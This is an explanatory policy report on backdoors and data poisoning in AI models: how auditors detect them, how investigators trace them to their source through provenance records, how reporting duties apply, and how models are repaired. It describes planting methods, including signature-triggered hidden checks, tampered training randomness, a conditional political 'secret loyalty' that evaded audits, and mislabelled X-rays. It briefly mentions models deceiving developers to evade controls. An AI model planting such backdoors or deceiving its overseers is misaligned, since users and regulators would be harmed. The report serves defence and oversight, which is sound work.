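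At a 1% false alarm rate, an auditor that could only question the models detected almost none of the attacks, while one that could only read the training data detected 23.1%. An auditor with access to both could use the data to decide what to test. In one audit, it read three coded examples, worked out the cipher and asked the original and fine-tuned models a harmful question in that cipher. The original gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one answered. The auditor could also find a backdoor's trigger in the data and try it on the model.

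More tools didn't always help, and the results depended on how the auditor worked. When a second AI reviewed ten separate audits before reaching a verdict, training data and questions alone were enough to detect 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so newer models may well do better. Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect, as expected, because its data contain nothing wrong.

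The false alarm rates come from only five harmless models. Some of the alarms were partly justified, because even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that favoured a particular politician, but only when a user already held certain extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met this condition. Auditors using five methods of questioning failed to detect the behaviour, even when they knew which views triggered it. When they knew the politician's name instead, the most successful method worked in 17% of attempts on one model.

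Lamerton and Roger then had another AI read 100 random conversations from the training data and rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data were poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was poisoned. Both shares are large, and if only 250 documents in a million were poisoned, the AI would have to read far more of the data to find them.

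Both experiments support keeping training data and giving auditors access to them, at least for fine-tuning sets, which are small enough to read. A provenance record can help expose a backdoor even when nothing in the record looks suspicious, because the auditor can use it to find the data that show what to test. This works only if the auditor has the data the model was trained on. In Egler and colleagues' scenario this is guaranteed, because the same company audits the data and trains the model on them. A notified body has no such guarantee, because it gets its copy from the provider.

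### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests won't solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect. An efficient test is, roughly, one that finishes in a practical amount of time. Their two main results cover testers with different access to the model.

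The first proof concerns testers who can only send inputs and read the answers. It applies to any model and uses digital signatures like those on software releases. The trainer adds a hidden check that triggers the trainer's chosen answer only when the input carries a valid signature. Without the secret key, finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes that unforgeable signatures exist, as most online security does.

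The second result covers testers who have everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to certain "random features" algorithms, which take random measurements of each input and learn how to combine them. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and the prescribed, clean data, and tampers only with the supposedly random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently tell the resulting model from one trained honestly.

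For an assessor, the second result is more troubling because every entry about the data would be true and the data would contain no poison. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for a much simpler kind of learning than training a modern language model, and they describe it as a proof of concept. The trainer must also control the random numbers. If someone outside the company chose them and secure hardware confirmed their use, the trainer couldn't plant a backdoor in this way.

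Both results assume that the trainer is dishonest, which fits provider tampering and some insider tampering. They don't show that a stranger who plants web pages, or a hospital employee who changes labels, can achieve the same secrecy. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such people can't if they influence the model only through the labels on its training examples:

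1. To plant the backdoor, the attacker supplies examples labelled according to a secret rule, and ordinary training teaches the model that rule.
2. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.
3. If the rule is too complex for the defender to learn in this way, it is also too complex for the attacker to teach.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was simple, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

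Kaneko's result narrows the theorem's reach but doesn't overturn it, because the result doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, control the random numbers or design the training inputs around a secret key. The result also concerns reconstructing a backdoor's rule from examples that do and don't trigger it, not discovering that a backdoor exists. An assessor with a clean-looking model usually has no such examples. A stored copy of the training data would contain the attacker's examples, but somebody would first have to identify them.

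### What a regulator could require today

A regulator could reasonably require testing now, as long as it matches the test to the model and the access available:

| Model | Access to require | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, such as the pneumonia software | Weights, plus clean and deliberately poisoned models of the same design | Trigger search and weight analysis |
| Fine-tuned language model | Fine-tuning data with a signed hash, the base model and the finished model | An audit that uses the data to choose its questions, and a comparison with the base model |
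| Language model with downloadable weights | Weights | A scan like Microsoft's |
| Language model available only through the developer's servers | Answers and token probabilities | Questioning, and comparison if the base model is available |

The EU AI Act complicates some of this testing because a notified body can see a model's parameters only as a last resort. The Commission could ask for scans in its technical specifications and let the provider run them while the notified body watches. A public buyer can write access to the parameters into the contract.

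A false alarm rate of 1% is a sensible target for a first screening. A regulator that tested 1,000 clean models would then have about ten to investigate by other means, such as a different test or a closer reading of the data. It shouldn't reject a model because of one alarm. Whoever sells the test should have to demonstrate the false alarm rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, they would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. None of the experiments on language models described here used nearly that many. The seller should also report how often the test detects weak backdoors, given what happened to the TrojAI detectors.

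How much a clean result lowers the probability of tampering depends on the test. Suppose an assessor reasonably puts the chance that somebody tampered with a fine-tuned model at 10%. If the model passes an audit as good as the best one in Egler and colleagues' table at a 1% false alarm rate, the chance falls to about 5%. If it passes an audit that consists only of questioning the models, the chance stays at almost exactly 10%. Both figures assume that the tampering resembles the attacks in that experiment.

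A tester could therefore honestly certify that "this test found no sign of a backdoor, and in trials it detected about half of the following kinds", but not that the model is free of backdoors. The certificate should name the tests, their false positive and false negative rates, and the access the tester had. It should also include a hash of the weights, because the result doesn't apply to a retrained model.

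## Tracing, reporting and withdrawing after a suspicion

A backdoor that tests miss before sale may still be discovered in use. Suppose a manufacturer trained its pneumonia software on 10,000 X-rays from each of ten hospitals. A customer's radiologist notices that the software has missed eight of the last ten pneumonia cases X-rayed on one make of portable machine, although it normally misses one case in ten.

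### Confirming that the fault is real

If the software really missed only one case in ten on that machine, it would miss eight or more in a set of ten about once in 2.7 million sets. But the radiologist chose this pattern after seeing the results, and a hospital has many machines and patient groups in which an unusual run could occur. The manufacturer should therefore repeat the comparison on new cases, using similar patients X-rayed on other machines as a control.

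Next, it can run the same X-rays through earlier versions of the software. If January's version finds the cases and July's misses them, the data added in between come under suspicion first. This works only if the manufacturer kept the old versions and recorded which data went into each.

Retraining the model straight away could destroy evidence. After a serious incident, the EU AI Act requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later investigation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives overwriting the training data as an example of such an alteration.

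### Estimating which examples caused the behaviour

Training data attribution starts from a bad output and ranks the training examples by how much each probably contributed to it. Gradient-based methods calculate how training on each example would change the model's parameters, and compare that with the change that would make the bad output more likely. Doing this for every example takes roughly as much computation as one training pass through the data. Other methods look for examples that produce similar activity inside the model, which takes less computation.

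Published results for tracing range from almost perfect to no better than chance. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) added a small grid to the corner of 1% of its training images. Its method found nearly all the responsible images, while older gradient-based methods performed poorly. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples contained a two-letter trigger. The paper's new method identified them with nearly 100% precision, while gradient-based methods again performed poorly because the poisoned examples closely resembled the clean ones.

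*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested a conditional backdoor in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Several existing tracing methods scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a random ranking scored 0.105. The results depended heavily on what the researchers traced. One method scored 0.095 when it traced the whole response and 0.296 when it traced only the model's preference for one answer over another.

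Both near-perfect results come from papers that introduced the winning method and tested it on fixed triggers the researchers had planted themselves. An investigator should use a ranking to choose which examples to read, then check it by removing the top-ranked examples, retraining the model and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

### Ten hospitals and retraining by halves

Removing a whole hospital's data is simpler than ranking 100,000 X-rays, and the manufacturer doesn't need a theory of how the attack worked. It leaves out the data from half the suspected hospitals, retrains, and tests the new model on the portable machine's X-rays. If the fault disappears, the culprit is among the hospitals left out; otherwise, it is among the rest. In this example, an employee at hospital 7 relabelled 200 pneumonia cases as healthy.

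| Run | Hospitals left out | Data used | Fault on the portable machine | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 50% | Remains | 6 to 10 |
| 2 | 6 and 7 | 80% | Disappears | 6 and 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 90% | Remains | 7 |
| Check | 7 | 90% | Disappears | 7 |

If training cost is proportional to the amount of data, the four runs cost 3.1 times as much as the original training. Leaving out each hospital in turn would take ten runs and cost nine times as much as the original.

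Better records shorten the search. If they show that only hospitals 3, 7 and 9 used that make of machine, the manufacturer can leave out hospital 3, then hospital 7, and get its answer in two runs at a cost of 1.8. With only a data card, it can't do the experiment because it doesn't know which X-rays to leave out.

The records also reduce the number of X-rays an expert has to read. An expert who recognised every false label would need to read about 1,500 X-rays from the whole dataset to have a 95% chance of finding one, but only 150 from hospital 7. If the portable machine took 1,250 of that hospital's X-rays, including all the relabelled ones, reading about 19 of those would be enough. Re-reading all 1,250 to correct the labels would take about 21 hours at a minute each.

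The method relies on several assumptions:

- Only one hospital is responsible. If hospitals 3 and 7 had each falsified enough labels to cause the fault alone, it would remain in every run, and the search would end by blaming hospital 10. The check would expose the mistake, because the fault would remain without hospital 10 too.
- The fault came from the hospitals. A backdoor that survived from a pre-trained model would also remain in every run and lead to hospital 10.
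- Each run gives a clear answer. If each verdict is right 95% of the time, four in a row are all right only 81% of the time, so the manufacturer may have to repeat runs.
- Leaving out honest data doesn't cause or hide the fault. Correct labels from hospitals 3 and 9 may have been offsetting some of the false ones, and a model trained on half the data may miss more pneumonia on every machine.

*UTrace* (2024), which traces poisoning to data owners, proves that even retraining from scratch without a suspect's data can fail to identify the culprit. It finds that approximate methods, which estimate the effect of removal without retraining, can work better when several owners are responsible.

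In federated learning, the manufacturer has to trace the fault through the model updates each hospital sent back. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) does this with those updates and copies of the model, both saved at intervals during training. The method doesn't work if the manufacturer starts saving them only after a complaint.

A developer can afford three extra training runs for an image classifier or a small fine-tuning set, but not for pretraining a large language model. The developer could instead train small models on the same groups of data, though this would miss a fault that appears only in large models.

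### Finding other models that learned from the same data

Hospital 7 may have supplied its X-rays to other companies. The manufacturer can trace its own products if its records can be searched by dataset as well as by model. Tracing other companies' products depends on the hospital knowing who received which files and being willing to tell those companies. The EU's public training summaries would help mainly if the X-rays were part of a large public dataset.

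There is also no widely used public list of poisoned datasets. The AI Incident Database organises reports of actual and alleged harm by event. The EU's new platform for security reports, described in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), passes information between national authorities and is organised by product. A useful list of datasets would need the version, the hashes of the affected files and the models known to have used them. It would also need to include the strength of the evidence, since a search by halves can wrongly implicate a hospital.

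### Telling the authorities

Most of the reporting duties don't ask whether anyone has poisoned the data. They depend on what the fault has done or might do.

| Duty | Must harm have occurred? | What must the company know? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Yes | That the system probably caused the harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements |
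| EU device law | No, if the fault might lead to death or serious harm | That a causal link is reasonably possible | 15 days, or less in urgent cases |
| FDA device reports | No, if a repeated malfunction would probably cause death or serious injury | Information that reasonably suggests this | Usually 30 days |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | That an attacker is exploiting a weakness, or that an incident severely affects security | 24 hours for an early warning |
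| California's frontier AI law | In three of four categories | That a critical safety incident has occurred | 15 days |
| New York's frontier AI law, from January 2027 | In three of four categories | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |

Article 73 covers incidents and malfunctions of high-risk systems that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. In its draft guidance, the European Commission counts misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as incidents or malfunctions, so an activated backdoor would easily count. Under the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), a "reasonable likelihood" that the system caused the harm is enough to require a report, even if the provider doesn't know why the system failed.

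The tampering may not cause a reportable harm. In the CV tool, the secret phrase pushes some applicants to the top, which is unfair to the rest but doesn't injure anyone. The draft guidance limits reportable rights breaches to large-scale ones, such as a recruitment system that excludes people by gender or ethnicity. The phrase is unrelated to either, so the provider could find 250 poisoned CVs in its training data and probably not have to report them under Article 73. The provider probably would have to report them if the trigger were a surname common in one ethnic group.

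It is debatable whether this duty has started. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but did not postpone Article 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date Article 73 began to apply to regulated products. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

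For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and device law deals with injuries. Both American and European device rules also cover dangerous malfunctions that haven't yet hurt anyone. They would probably cover the pneumonia software missing eight cases out of ten, even if doctors caught every error. But the manufacturer can report the malfunction without mentioning poisoning, and the regulator may record it as an ordinary loss of accuracy.

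Vulnerability reporting is less suited to suspected poisoning. Section 524B requires plans for handling cybersecurity weaknesses in devices, but a manufacturer may not see 200 false labels as a cybersecurity weakness. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices. For other products, a company that only suspects poisoning may not yet know that an attacker is exploiting anything, though it might still have to report a severe effect on the product's security.

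The state laws apply only to developers of the largest models. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

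A backdoor that makes a coding agent run an attacker's program would fit one of the first three categories only if it hurt somebody or caused enormous damage. It might fit the fourth if the agent also hid its actions from the developer, but a lawyer could argue that the attacker, not the agent, deceived the developer. Arnold and Llerena think even the July break-in at Hugging Face arguably fell outside these laws. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the break-in was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be.

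The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The report doesn't have to identify the training data. California requires the same information, according to the text of its law on CounselStack. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, so another developer that used the same poisoned data might never learn of the incident.

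*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) criticises the reliance on confirmed harm, noting that countries must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization without waiting for an outbreak. It also calls for authorities to group incidents with the same root cause, as EU financial rules already require. Grouping matters for a narrow backdoor, because each missed case of pneumonia looks like an ordinary error on its own. A duty to report every suspicion would swamp the authorities with false alarms, but a fault that the company has reproduced and linked to altered data is much stronger evidence than a suspicion alone.

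### Repairing or withdrawing the model

The quickest safeguard is to stop using the software on the portable machine's X-rays. The manufacturer can also go back to a version from before the false labels arrived, if it kept one and knows when they arrived.

Deleting the 200 X-rays doesn't undo what the model has learned from them. Retraining on corrected data removes their influence if the investigators found enough of them. *Delta-Influence* (2024) cites experiments in which removing a random half of the poisoned data and retraining didn't eliminate even fairly simple attacks. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents in a language model's training data and the developer found 750, the remaining 250 could still be enough for the attack to work, as 250 were in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment.

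Machine unlearning modifies a trained model to weaken the influence of particular training examples, without retraining it from scratch. One approach finds the parameters that matter much more for the poisoned examples than for the rest, and shrinks them. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) adapts this approach for cases where investigators have found only some of the poison. The adapted method lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the earlier version.

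*MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods using a complete list of the poisoned images, which real investigators rarely have. The results still varied considerably with the type of attack. When the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method no longer preserved the model's accuracy. A hospital could accept unlearning as a temporary repair while the manufacturer retrains the model, but it should test the repaired model on the portable machine and on ordinary cases.

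Article 20 of the AI Act will fill part of the gap left by Article 73. A provider with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Article 20 will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, like the other postponed duties. In the United States, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must generally report the action to the FDA within 10 working days.

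Neither rule retrieves every copy of a model. A company can replace a model on its own servers in an afternoon, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded and fine-tuned.

### How long the evidence lasts

Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation for a high-risk system for 10 years after the system goes on the market. EU device law sets a similar period, counted from the last device sold, and extends it to 15 years for implants. The standard FDA has adopted requires manufacturers to keep records for the device's expected lifetime, and for at least two years after its release.

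These rules require manufacturers to keep a description of the training data, but not necessarily the data itself. A manufacturer could keep perfect documentation for 10 years and delete the X-rays after one year. A stored hash would prove that a recovered copy was genuine, but nobody could re-read the X-rays or retrain a model using only the hashes.

Logs of the system's use can disappear sooner. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. In the lung cancer scenario, the pattern took years to emerge, so the early logs might already be gone. The five-year retention rule in New York's frontier law applies to information the developer redacted from published documents, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) shows.

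Authorities can order a company to keep more records once they know about a problem. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August to keep all its records of the Hugging Face incident. Such a letter can't recover data that a company has already deleted. A purchasing contract can require the supplier to keep the training data, code and old model versions for as long as the software is in use. Privacy law may limit this for patients' records, but the contributing hospital could then keep the originals.

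### Whether records are worth more for tracing

The ten-hospital example supports the view that provenance is more useful for tracing tampering than for detecting it. Before the radiologist complained, the hospital name on each X-ray gave no reason to suspect one file more than another. Afterwards, the hospital name narrowed the search from 100,000 X-rays to 10,000, and the machine name narrowed it to 1,250.

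Provenance records help most with supplier tampering, because they divide the data into groups that investigators can remove and test. They help less with text planted on the web, because a billion pages come from millions of sites and the original page may have vanished. A record of parent models can point to an inherited backdoor, but the parent model's publisher may hold the only data that would explain it. A provider that planted the behaviour itself can falsify or destroy the records.

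Tracing starts from a suspicion, and a narrow backdoor may never raise one. However, monthly label counts for each hospital and machine might have pointed to hospital 7 before the software missed any cases.
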